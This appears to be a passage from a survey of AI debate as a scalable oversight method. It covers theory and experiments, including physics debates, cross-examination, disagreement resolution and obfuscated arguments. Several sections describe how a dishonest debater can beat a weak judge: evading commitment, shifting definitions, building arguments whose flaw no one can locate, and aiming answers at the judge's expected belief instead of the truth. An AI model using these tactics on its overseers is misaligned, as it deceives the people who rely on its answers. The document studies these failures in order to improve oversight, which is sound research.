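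All of this applies to arguments that a patient enough person could check from beginning to end. A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, is meant to handle long arguments in which the honest side cannot find the error.

### When the debaters have to learn what the judge accepts

Irving et al. and Brown-Cohen et al. treat the correct answer as a fixed function that the AI systems can compute and the judge cannot. In their models, the debaters also know how the judge will rule. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) points out that debaters in training would have to learn the function from the judge's verdicts.

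In Lechner and colleagues' model, a Proposer states an answer and defends it, a Responder argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of rules that the judge might be following, but not which one. Nobody shows them the correct answer, which is defined as the answer that the Proposer can defend before this judge against every possible reply. The function to be learned therefore depends on a rule that the debaters have not yet identified. If the judge makes no mistakes and the debaters play perfectly, the correct answer wins by definition, but it is uncertain whether the debaters will find it.

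One example shows how training can leave a Proposer giving the wrong answer indefinitely. The same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and the Proposer has two arguments to choose from. One always leads the judge to the correct verdict. With the other, the verdict follows the Responder's reply. A Responder that prepares only for the worst case may as well concede, because the Proposer might have an unbeatable argument every time. A quarter of the time, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weaker argument. It then wins every round and never has a reason to change. Lechner and colleagues fix this by not counting the rounds that the Responder could not have won. The Responder then contests every round, and the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however long training lasts.

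In another example, debaters can give wrong answers because they are opposed. They know the correct answer to almost every question, but the Proposer can be sure of winning with it only by guessing which of two arguments the judge will accept, and this varies unpredictably from question to question. Opposed debaters that play as well as they can may give the wrong answer in half the rounds, while debaters that cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake.

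Lechner and colleagues also consider a judge who sometimes gives the wrong verdict. In ordinary machine learning from labelled examples, a good learner given k wrong labels need not make many more than k additional mistakes. In debate, the number of additional mistakes can be proportional to k times d, where d is the number of mistakes that the best learner would make under a faultless judge. Suppose d is 20 and the judge is wrong in 1 per cent of rounds. The debaters could be wrong in 20 per cent of rounds, give or take a constant factor. Lechner and colleagues constructed these cases for a proof, not as estimates for real judges, but the cases cast doubt on the idea that occasional errors of judgement will average out over training.

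### Feature debates

A debate may also be too short to cover everything relevant. Kovařík and Carey study this in a model they call feature debate, in which debaters argue only by revealing facts. The world consists of a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question is the value of some quantity f, also between 0 and 1, that depends on the features. Each debater states an answer, then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. They cannot lie about a feature, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge could check.

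The judge begins with accurate probabilities for all the features. At the end, her estimate f̂ is the average value of f across all the worlds that fit what she has seen:

f̂ = E[f | revealed features]

If the debaters' answers are a₁ and a₂ and the judge's estimate is f̂, the first debater's reward is |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second's is the negative of this. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins. As in the bridge example, the judge is naive and ignores the fact that the debaters chose what to show her. A debater therefore does best by giving the answer the judge will end up believing, whether or not it is true.

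If f depends on no more than N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so the truth wins. If it depends on N + 1, the error can be as large as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that can produce such large errors. Some are unfair to one side, such as whether a bridge is safe when safety requires that it passed every inspection.

Other questions leave the judge confused until the end. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches are on. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, the judge stays at 50 per cent until she has seen the last one. If she expects most switches to be off, she does worse, confidently reversing her opinion each time a debater shows her one that is on, because she assumes there won't be another.

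The remaining kind of question rewards stalling. A debater reveals an unlikely problem that would ruin the opponent's case, and the opponent has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fact that solves it. Some problems take several turns to explain away, so a debater with a weak case can use up the debate this way. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the result changes much when the debaters speak in the opposite order. If it does, the debate is probably far from rewarding the truth.

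The model gives better results when the features are independent pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question, as when somebody lists the pros and cons of a car. Each piece then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, or equivalently adds a fixed amount to their logarithm:

final log-odds = initial log-odds + the sum of the strengths of the revealed evidence

Each debater reveals its strongest evidence, the order of speaking no longer matters, and there is only one best answer to give. If the debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge can also stop once the losing side can no longer catch up. The remaining error equals the difference between the evidence that each side had no time to reveal.

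That difference can still reverse the verdict. Suppose one side has two strong pieces of evidence, each of which multiplies the odds in its favour by 8, and the other side has twelve weak pieces, each of which halves those odds. Starting from even odds, all the evidence together gives odds of 64 to 1 against the first side. But if each side may reveal only up to three pieces, the judge ends up with odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the first side. Short debates therefore favour a side with a few strong points over one with many weak points.

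Kovařík and Carey also limit how much each argument can convey. A debater may reveal only one binary digit of a feature at a time, much as someone might learn a person's city before their street. If each feature matters at most half as much as the one before it, the error after N rounds shrinks roughly as 1/2^√N, and after 100 rounds it is less than a thousandth of the largest possible error. The debaters can ignore most features because they know in advance which ones hardly matter. On many practical questions, though, people also disagree about how much each consideration matters.

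### A claim with ten features

Whether the true answer wins depends heavily on the type of question and on the judge, as an invented example shows. A claim has ten features, each of which either holds or fails. The judge thinks each feature is as likely to hold as to fail, and both debaters know all the facts.

Suppose first that the claim is true only if all ten features hold. As with the bridge, the honest debater can refute a false claim by revealing one feature that doesn't hold, but may have to reveal all ten to establish a true one.

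Now suppose the question is what share of the ten features hold, and seven do, so the correct answer is 0.7. Each debater may reveal three features. The one arguing for a higher share reveals three that hold, and its opponent reveals the three that fail. A judge who takes this at face value counts the three that hold and assumes that half of the four unseen features also hold, which gives 5 out of 10. A debater who honestly answered 0.7 would lose to one who answered 0.5, even though every fact the judge heard was true.

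A more careful judge would do no better with three reveals each, because both sides use their full allowance and she cannot tell which had more to show. With four reveals each, one side reveals four features that hold, while the other reveals three that fail and then stops. The second side would have revealed a fourth failure if there were one, so she concludes that the remaining three features hold and arrives at 0.7. The table shows what each judge concludes as the allowance increases.

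| Reveals allowed per side | Judge who takes reveals at face value | Judge who also considers what a side fails to produce |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Five reveals per side would be enough for the careful judge whatever the true share, because either one side runs out or the features split five to five and she sees all of them. But she has to know that there are exactly ten features, and she has to trust the debaters to find every point in their favour. Real debaters can miss points, as honest debaters did in many of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong. A judge who assumed that debaters left out only points that didn't exist would have drawn false conclusions from some of these omissions.

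### Persuasion by interested parties

Economists studied how to learn from biased advisers long before AI debate existed. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between such advisers brings out all the relevant information when the decision maker can verify what they reveal. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker thinks strategically and is well informed about the issue and the advisers' interests. In the ten-feature example, she could question a single advocate of a high share and assume that any feature it does not reveal fails to hold. If the advocate may reveal as many features as it likes, its best move is to reveal all seven that hold.

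Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, though it can help if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. The judge who takes reveals at face value is this kind of decision maker. If she heard only the advocate of a high share, she would see seven features that hold, give half credit for the other three and arrive at 0.85. With an opponent and enough time, she reaches 0.7, because one side or the other wants her to see each feature.

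Milgrom and Roberts's condition for full revelation, as the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, is that at least one adviser must want the decision maker to know the truth, whatever it is. Debaters who have to defend opposite answers meet this condition, but those who choose their own answers may not, as the two economists in the minimum-wage example showed.

Advisers often cannot prove everything they say. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) worked out when a decision maker can still learn the full truth, even if she knows very little about the advisers' preferences or strategies. They found that she needs surprisingly little proof if she knows that the advisers want different things.

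The ten-feature claim shows how this is possible. Suppose one debater must state which of the ten features hold and which fail, and the other may challenge a single entry, which is the only one the judge checks. The opponent can refute the list exactly when it contains a false entry, so the judge needs one check instead of the seven reveals required before. The same reasoning allowed Alice and Bob to settle a million-step simulation by checking one step. It does not apply to feature debates, because debaters there can reveal facts but cannot make broader claims that an opponent could refute.

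The judge must be able to check the challenged entry. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision maker can rely on two well-informed and opposed advisers when misreporting is prohibitively expensive. In many situations, however, the information is not fully verifiable and people can misreport it at a reasonable cost. An AI debater faces no penalty for a lie the judge cannot check, unless the opponent can lead the argument to something the judge can check.

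*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) comes closest to modelling a short debate on a question that requires weighing up several considerations. Five equally important aspects each favour one of two debaters, and the listener wants to side with the debater favoured by most of them. There are 32 possible combinations, but time allows only two arguments in total. If only one debater speaks, and wins by citing any two aspects in its favour, the listener is wrong in ten of the 32 cases. The best rule for a single speaker reduces this to four mistakes, by requiring the speaker to cite either two of the first three aspects or both of the last two. If both debaters speak at once, with one argument each, the best rule produces the equivalent of five mistakes. If one speaks and the other replies, the best rule produces three.

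Under this best rule, the listener treats equally important arguments differently. If the first debater cites aspect 1, the second can win only by replying with aspect 2. Replying with aspect 3 loses, even though it matters just as much. The rule works because the second debater would cite aspect 2 if it could. When it cites something else, the listener learns that aspect 2 favours the first debater, as aspect 1 does, even though neither debater cited aspect 2.

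People may already reason a little like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. They could reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, although its closeness to Bangkok is irrelevant to the question. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that this choice, which some would call a fallacy, may reflect the logic of a good debating rule. A judge who instead just counted the points on each side would find each of these debates a one-to-one draw.

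### Which conditions a weighing-up question breaks

Suppose a city council asks two AI debaters whether to close the main street to cars. The debaters may agree that noise will fall by a third and that deliveries will take longer, but disagree about whether the quiet is worth the delay. Neither has said anything false about the noise or the deliveries, so their dispute does not come down to a false step. The first premise of the PSPACE argument, that a false claim must contain a false part, therefore does not hold here.

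Irving and colleagues recognised this difficulty and suggested that one debater could summarise all the evidence while the other could challenge any part of it. They expect this to work perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are not sure that it works in general. In the main street case, one consideration may change the importance of another. Longer deliveries matter more if the shops are already struggling, so the council cannot give them a fixed weight before considering the rest.

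The council also has no complete list of considerations. In the ten-feature example, the judge knew how many features there were, so she learned something when one side ran out of points. Here either debater can always think of another consideration, such as the effect on ambulances or on the Saturday market. The council therefore cannot tell when a side has run out, and a debater who wants to stall can keep adding them.

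Even if the debaters narrow the dispute to a single step, that step may be how much an hour of quiet is worth to residents. The PSPACE argument requires the judge to answer this correctly. Doubly-efficient debate requires only a correct prediction of how people would answer, so it avoids the question of what makes a value judgement correct. But if residents are almost evenly divided on many such points, doubly-efficient debate may save the council little work compared with asking residents about everything.

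Some questions that involve weighing avoid these problems. If the council had to choose between two builders under a published scheme, with fixed criteria and a set number of points for each, a wrong total would have to include a wrong score. The debaters could find that score and the council could check it. But the scheme works only because somebody has already decided which criteria count and how much, and a debate about that decision would have the same problems.

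## Ambiguous questions and answers that need qualification

In most debate experiments, one of the two answers is right and the other is wrong. Many questions do not divide so neatly.

Some questions contain a word with several meanings. Viruses carry genes and evolve, but they cannot reproduce without a host cell. Two debaters can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether viruses are alive, because they mean different things by "alive". Asking the questioner which meaning they had in mind may not help, since they may never have chosen one.

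A question can also assume something false. Suppose a doctor asks which of two drugs caused a patient's rash, when the rash appears only in people who take both. Either answer would be wrong, but each debater can truthfully show that the drug its opponent blames does not cause the rash on its own.

Other questions have a true answer that needs a qualification. For example, a fruit grower might ask whether there will be a frost on Friday night. The best answer may be "over most of the orchard", "it depends on whether the sky clears" or "60 per cent likely". Someone who answered just "yes" or "no" would be claiming more than anybody knows.

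In all of these cases, a debater can win with a misleading answer without saying anything that its opponent can show to be false.

### How dishonest debaters won the physics debates

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, describe debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in late 2019 to find rules that would let a non-expert get correct answers out of experts. They used short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Both debaters understood the physics. One argued honestly for the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge had up to ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time, because they were looking for a systematic advantage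 for honesty that was clear without a statistical test.

In the early debates, the debaters wrote free-text messages of up to 350 characters, and the plan was to show the transcripts to online workers. Barnes and colleagues then switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

Dishonest debaters often avoided committing themselves. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered.

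Dishonest debaters also gained by framing the problem in the wrong way, then making claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such a framework than when they presented their own argument.

Barnes and colleagues responded by making the debaters choose one claim and spend the next round on it. In theory, this should expose the faulty step, but a dishonest debater could avoid that by shifting definitions. One debate concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement does not. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the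 water spill over, but there is no increase. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could choose the meaning that made that step true. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which somebody makes a strong claim and retreats to a weaker one when challenged.

The judge cannot simply punish ambiguity, because an honest debater with 250 characters to explain an unfamiliar concept will be ambiguous too.

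Barnes and colleagues looked for physics problems with one clearly right answer for anybody who understood them. While preparing the dishonest arguments for several promising questions, they discovered that the question was underspecified and that a different answer was reasonable. They hoped to fix such questions by changing the set-up. The debates therefore show that ambiguous arguments can defeat the right answer even when the question is clear, but they are weaker evidence about questions whose ambiguity nobody can remove.

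### Judging objections and cross-examining copies

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues eventually favoured, one debater makes a claim, the other attaches an objection, and the judge decides whether the claim with the objection is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. A debater can therefore win by adding a qualification, and the judge does not have to decide whether the claim is true. Suppose the claim is that pay at a factory rose last year, and the objection is that only the managers' pay rose. The judge can see that the objection improves the answer without settling what "pay" means.

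The debaters can also argue about whether an objection is a good one:

1. Each debater supports their position with two to four short claims.
2. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument, or to the way its parts fit together.
3. The debater under attack either concedes an objection, which then becomes part of their argument, or challenges it.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose it, to make the test harder.
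5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

Debaters can therefore end up arguing about the question itself. In the rash example, a debater could object that the answer wrongly assumes a single drug is responsible. The next round would then be about whether the drugs cause the rash only in combination, which medical evidence could settle. In the virus example, the next round would be about which meaning of "alive" is more helpful, and the judge might find that no easier to decide than the original question.

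Cross-examination is a way to deal with shifting definitions. A debater can question a copy of the opponent taken from the point when it made an earlier statement. The copy has no record of the debate after that point, so it cannot adapt its answer to the latest challenge. The debater can ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. What happens next depends on the reply:

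- If the copies usually say "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water.
- If they usually say "the ice and the air", the honest debater points out that the air does not sink lower but escapes.
- If they contradict each other, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.
- If they refuse to answer, the honest debater rephrases the question and, if that fails, quotes the refusal.

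Cross-examination also strengthens the complexity result. In the simulated weather example, the debaters could describe the halfway state in full. If a full description is too long for the judge to read, a dishonest debater can give a vague one, which fits the first half of the simulation under one interpretation and the second half under another. The honest debater then cannot tell which half to challenge. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask earlier copies of the dishonest debater about individual details, so the dishonest debater must either stick to one complete description or contradict itself. With optimal play, debate can then answer questions in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE. For these questions, a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof may be far too long for any judge to read.

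Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues designed substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the earlier point. The opponent then commits to a meaning, and both continue from there. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, which is weaker evidence than a measured success rate.

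Barnes and colleagues also had doubts about using cross-examination in training. A debater has to give the same answers as its own copies while remaining unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy of it. They think this game has no equilibrium, which matters because the theoretical case for honesty is about what debaters do in equilibrium. Their debates also exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments, which cross-examination does not solve.

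### Objections from readers

Cross-examination works best if the honest debater can predict how the opponent's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues assume the honest debater can, because the debaters are copies of the same model. One commenter on their write-up replies that two copies with different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and learn little about the other's. Another commenter suggests letting the debaters share their internal computations, which Irving and colleagues had also proposed.

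Other comments concern a version for teams of two, which Barnes and colleagues had not tested. Each debater has a partner who waits outside. A debater who suspects the opponent of changing a definition can issue a challenge. The opponent's partner, having seen only the earlier part of the debate, answers the same question as the opponent, and the challenger's partner tries to guess who gave which answer. If the guess is right, the challenger wins the debate. A commenter points out that a blind guess is right half the time, so anybody with less than an even chance of winning should issue a challenge, even if they suspect nothing. Another suggests that the challenger should win whenever two partners give different answers to a yes-or-no question, but admits that a challenger could then ask something so obscure that honest partners would disagree.

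Another comment concerns questions that have no single right answer. The commenter argues that people have dealt with the question of whether viruses are alive by understanding the complications and no longer insisting on a yes or no. Judges could be allowed to declare a tie, but many debates might then end in uninformative ties, and a tie is little use to somebody who has to choose between two actions.

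Cross-examination can establish what a debater meant, but the questioner's meaning is harder to establish. In the same discussion, one of the researchers explains that they define a question by how its writer would have answered requests for clarification when writing it. The researcher is fairly comfortable with this for questions that debaters ask each other, but less sure about the question that starts the debate, because its meaning might have to include things the questioner did not yet know. Somebody who asks whether viruses are alive may not know enough biology to say which definition of "alive" would serve their purpose. If the debaters explain the biology first, they can influence which definition the questioner chooses.

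### What a forced choice does to a qualified truth

In most experiments, the researchers assign one answer to each debater. Suppose one debater must answer "yes" to the fruit grower's question and the other "no", when a frost is 60 per cent likely. Neither can give the best answer, which is that a frost is 60 per cent likely, and the debater for "yes" weakens its own case if it mentions that figure. A judge who weighs the evidence perfectly will choose "yes" because it is more likely to be right, but she would also choose it if a frost were 51 or 99 per cent likely. Training on her verdicts would teach a model to answer "yes" in all these cases.

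A qualified answer should be harder to refute than an unqualified one, provided the judge understands the difference. A single sheltered tree that keeps its blossom disproves "every tree will lose its blossom", but not "most trees will lose their blossom". If the judge counts that tree against both claims, the qualified answer loses this advantage, and the judge may prefer the debater who sounds more certain.

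The judge can preserve some of the uncertainty by reporting a degree of confidence. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a debate in which the judge should decide with high confidence only after hearing a fully satisfactory reason, even if one debater has argued much better than the other. Irving and colleagues suggest letting the judge award any score from −1 to 1, with the opponent receiving the opposite score. If only winning counts, a debater who is behind has reason to gamble, perhaps by making a misleading claim. A graded score discourages gambles that lower the debater's expected score, though the judge has to supply more information. It also suits "60 per cent likely" better than "it depends", since the judge cannot use a single number to tell the grower that the valley will freeze and the slope will not.

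### Debaters who choose their own answers

The original proposal does not assign sides to the debaters. Kenton and colleagues tested a partial version of this, which they call open debate. One debater, the protagonist, chooses which of two answers to defend, and its opponent has to defend the other. They compared this with open consultancy, where a consultant chooses an answer and faces no opponent. The protagonist or consultant chose the correct answer on 88 per cent of the questions about a hidden article, 84 per cent of those where the judge saw everything, and 71 per cent of those with images.

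The opponent helped most when the protagonist chose the wrong answer. In those cases, judges were much more accurate in open debate than in open consultancy. This matters for oversight because a weak judge most needs help when the stronger model is mistaken. But the opponent had the correct answer to defend. If the question were which of two drugs caused the rash, both answers would be wrong, so the opponent could only offer another wrong answer.

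Kenton and colleagues leave to future work a version of debate in which both debaters choose their answers freely and may agree. Elasky and colleagues did let the critic agree with the proposer, but the programs and puzzle solutions in their experiment were either right or wrong. Michael and colleagues propose training the debater to write its own answer, which would allow it to say "only in combination" or "it depends". They suggest training an AI judge to predict either the reference answer or the confidence that human judges express. An ambiguous question may have no reference answer, which would leave only the human judges' confidence for the AI judge to predict.

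A debater that writes its own answers could also say that the question has no clear answer. Irving and colleagues argue for rewarding justified admissions of ignorance, and they give the example of a long board game. Alice claims that the game will not be resolved within 100 moves. She then plays to prolong it while Bob tries to finish it, and if he fails, she has proved her claim.

There is no equivalent test for ambiguity. A debater can show the judge two meanings of "alive" that lead to different answers, but the opponent can reply that the questioner obviously meant one of them. The judge then has to decide whether the question is ambiguous and, as with admissions of ignorance, can accept such claims too readily or too rarely.

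### When each debater states a probability

Letting debaters state a probability seems to solve the fruit grower's problem. Suppose each debater privately writes down the chance of a frost. They then reveal their numbers and argue, the judge forms her own estimate, and the debater whose number is closer to hers wins. Suppose also that the best estimate from the available evidence is 60 per cent, and that both debaters know this.

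The debaters do not know what the judge will believe after the debate. Suppose they think she is equally likely to end up at 30, 50, 70, 80 or 90 per cent, whatever numbers they state. If one debater honestly says 60 and the other says 70, the honest one wins only if the judge ends up at 30 or 50, which happens 40 per cent of the time.

An answer of 70 is more likely than not to beat any other number. It beats a lower number if the judge ends up at 70, 80 or 90, and a higher number if she ends up at 30, 50 or 70. Both debaters therefore do best by stating 70, the median of the beliefs they expect the judge to reach, and a coin toss settles the tie. A debater who switches to the honest answer reduces its chance of winning from 50 to 40 per cent.

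Changing the reward does not necessarily help. In Kovařík and Carey's feature debates, the reward depends on the distance from the judge's estimate, and a debater's best answer is also the median of the judge's possible beliefs. If the reward depended on the squared distance, the best answer would be the average of those beliefs, which is 64 per cent. Both rules lead the debaters to predict the judge and give no weight to the 60 per cent that they know to be the best estimate.

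The honest answer does best if, after the debate, the judge is no more likely to overestimate than to underestimate. If she were equally likely to end up at 40, 55, 60, 65 or 90, both debaters would state the median, 60. She could still be far off in a particular debate. But if every judge remembered last year's terrible frost and ended up ten points too high, the debaters would add ten points to their answers.

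When both debaters state the same number, neither can gain from the argument that follows, so the judge may hear little of the evidence. Each debater keeps to that number because of what it expects would happen if it stated a different one and had to defend it.

With a frost, the grower could wait until Saturday and score the debaters on what happened. A well-known rule gives each debater a penalty equal to the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, counting a frost as 1 and no frost as 0. If the chance of a frost is p and a debater states x, its expected penalty is

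p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

which is lowest when x = p. Honesty is then the best policy whatever the judge believes. This works only for questions that events eventually settle. Nothing will happen on Saturday to settle whether viruses are alive.

### Looking for the source of a disagreement

A debater who realises midway that both sides are partly right gains nothing by saying so if that would lose the debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the contest with a joint search for the truth, based on methods from human mediation. Two AI consultants answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, looks for the premise or step that causes the disagreement (the "crux"), and decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and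 a weaker judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions from three sets, keeping only those that exactly one of the two consultants initially answered correctly. They used two pairs of consultants, with GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B as judges. Newer models have since overtaken the consultants. In the debates, each consultant had to defend its first answer throughout. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

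| Source of the answer | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Judge after double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Judge after debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| The better consultant alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

After a debate, the judges did about as well as if they had guessed between the two answers. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of questions, consultants and judge, and the difference was statistically reliable in eight. It also beat debate in nearly all combinations when Jiang and colleagues balanced the questions so that each consultant was right about half the time.

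With the first pair of consultants, judges did better after double consultancy, which presents two separate cases, than after disagreement resolution. Averaged over both pairs, the better consultant's first answer was more accurate than any method that involved a judge. With the first pair, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points ahead of debate for the weakest judges but about three points behind it for stronger ones.

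The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed little because the consultants nearly always reached agreement, and it accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues call it an "agreement trap" when the consultants agree on the wrong answer. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, GPT-4o-mini was right only 38.6 per cent of the time with the first pair. One consultant had started with the right answer, so the pair had usually abandoned it. Their stated confidence was little help in spotting these errors, because it tended to remain high when they settled on the wrong answer.

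Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow instructions and reason in good faith. They did not train any models on the results, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model could undermine disagreement resolution as well as debate. The experiment therefore shows that cooperative models can sometimes help a weak judge more than models with fixed positions, but not what models would do if they were rewarded for getting their own answer accepted.

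It also did not test ambiguous questions. Every question had a reference answer, and one of the consultants had found it. The rules allowed a consultant only to keep its answer or adopt the other's, so the two could not have settled on "it depends" even if a question had been ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues note that when disagreements arise naturally, it is harder to guarantee that each has a well-defined true answer. Looking for the crux might be more useful for ambiguous questions than for the ones they chose. Two models that disagreed about whether viruses are alive could discover that they were using "alive" in different senses and tell the judge, but the rules would have to let them give that as their answer.

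## True answers that rest on long arguments

Even when a question has one right answer and both debaters agree on what its words mean, the honest debater may be unable to show where the opponent's argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe this as the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are long and contain an error that neither debater can locate. Both may still know that the conclusion is false, because they can work out the answer another way.

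Length alone does not make an argument obfuscated. The simulated weather system had a million steps, but Bob could compute all of them, so he always knew which half contained the error. Cross-examination can resolve ambiguity, which is a different problem from obfuscation, by forcing a debater to say whether "the iceberg" includes the air bubble, but it cannot help when every step is already clear and the debater who wrote the argument does not know which one is wrong.

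Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who says that it is prime can pick some number X and claim that no prime up to X divides it, and that no prime between X and the number itself does either. At least one of these claims is false, but if an honest debater could reliably tell which, they could factor the number.

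A judge might learn to distrust this trick, since factoring is well known to be much harder than testing for primes. The physics debates produced arguments that were harder to recognise, and Barnes and Christiano believe they can construct one for every physics question they studied. They look for a sub-claim that would support the answer if true, and that has about a 50 per cent chance of being true even if the answer is wrong.

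The method is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a claim A that neither side can settle, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Logicians count an if-then claim as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, only the first assertion is false. Either way, exactly one of the two is false, and neither debater knows which. With a variant of this step, the debater can keep splitting the assertions without adding errors, so after ten rounds only one of the 1,024 assertions is false.

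### Why the judge cannot tell the difference

Barnes and Christiano's case that such arguments can defeat debate has five premises:

1. A few flawed steps invalidate the dishonest argument, which is so long that checking steps at random is unlikely to find one.
2. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
3. Some honest arguments are just as long, and a few flaws would invalidate them too.
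4. A dishonest opponent can answer an honest argument in the same way, by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere.
5. The honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

If all five hold, the judge sees much the same debate whether the long argument is honest or not. One debater says the argument is probably sound, the other says it probably isn't, and nearly every step the judge checks is right.

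The physics debates provide some evidence that honest arguments can be this long. Two of them already had around 30 steps each, even though Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of either one. Where the steps ended, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and each is 99 per cent likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 100 steps are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure of the whole argument, the judge would have to be about 99.9 per cent sure of each step.

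The errors may not be independent, however. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right. If the steps are either all right or all wrong, the chance that they are all right is also 99 per cent. If exactly one step is always wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, that chance is zero. Confidence in the individual steps is therefore a poor guide to whether the whole argument is right.

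Checking a few steps of a long argument helps very little. Suppose a judge thinks a 100-step argument is as likely to be sound as to contain one false step. If she checks ten steps and finds no error, the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. She would have to check nearly all the steps to be confident. Barnes and Christiano point out that if there is enough computing power for that, the debaters could simply write out their whole arguments and let a model check them.

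The judge could instead reject every long argument. This would block obfuscated arguments, but it would also block true answers that only a long argument can support. Barnes and Christiano expect such answers to be common because experts often know things for reasons they cannot explain briefly. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may see the answer at once but need many small steps to convince a layperson. Rejecting long arguments would also favour whichever answer has the shorter case, as with the bridge that is safe only if it passed every inspection.

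Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws. The argument must therefore be either short or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still lists a solution to this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, among its requirements.

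### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument, which gives up the advantage of examining only a small part of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) tries to keep that advantage by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, without finding the false one. Alice then has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

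1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gives her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
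4. These probabilities together imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. At the last level, a person judges the subclaim that Alice has picked. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that judgement, and whether she had predicted the direction of his error.

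Bob's reward is always the opposite of Alice's. If he first says that a claim is 30 per cent likely and his later probabilities imply 80 per cent, Alice gains by having said that 30 was too low.

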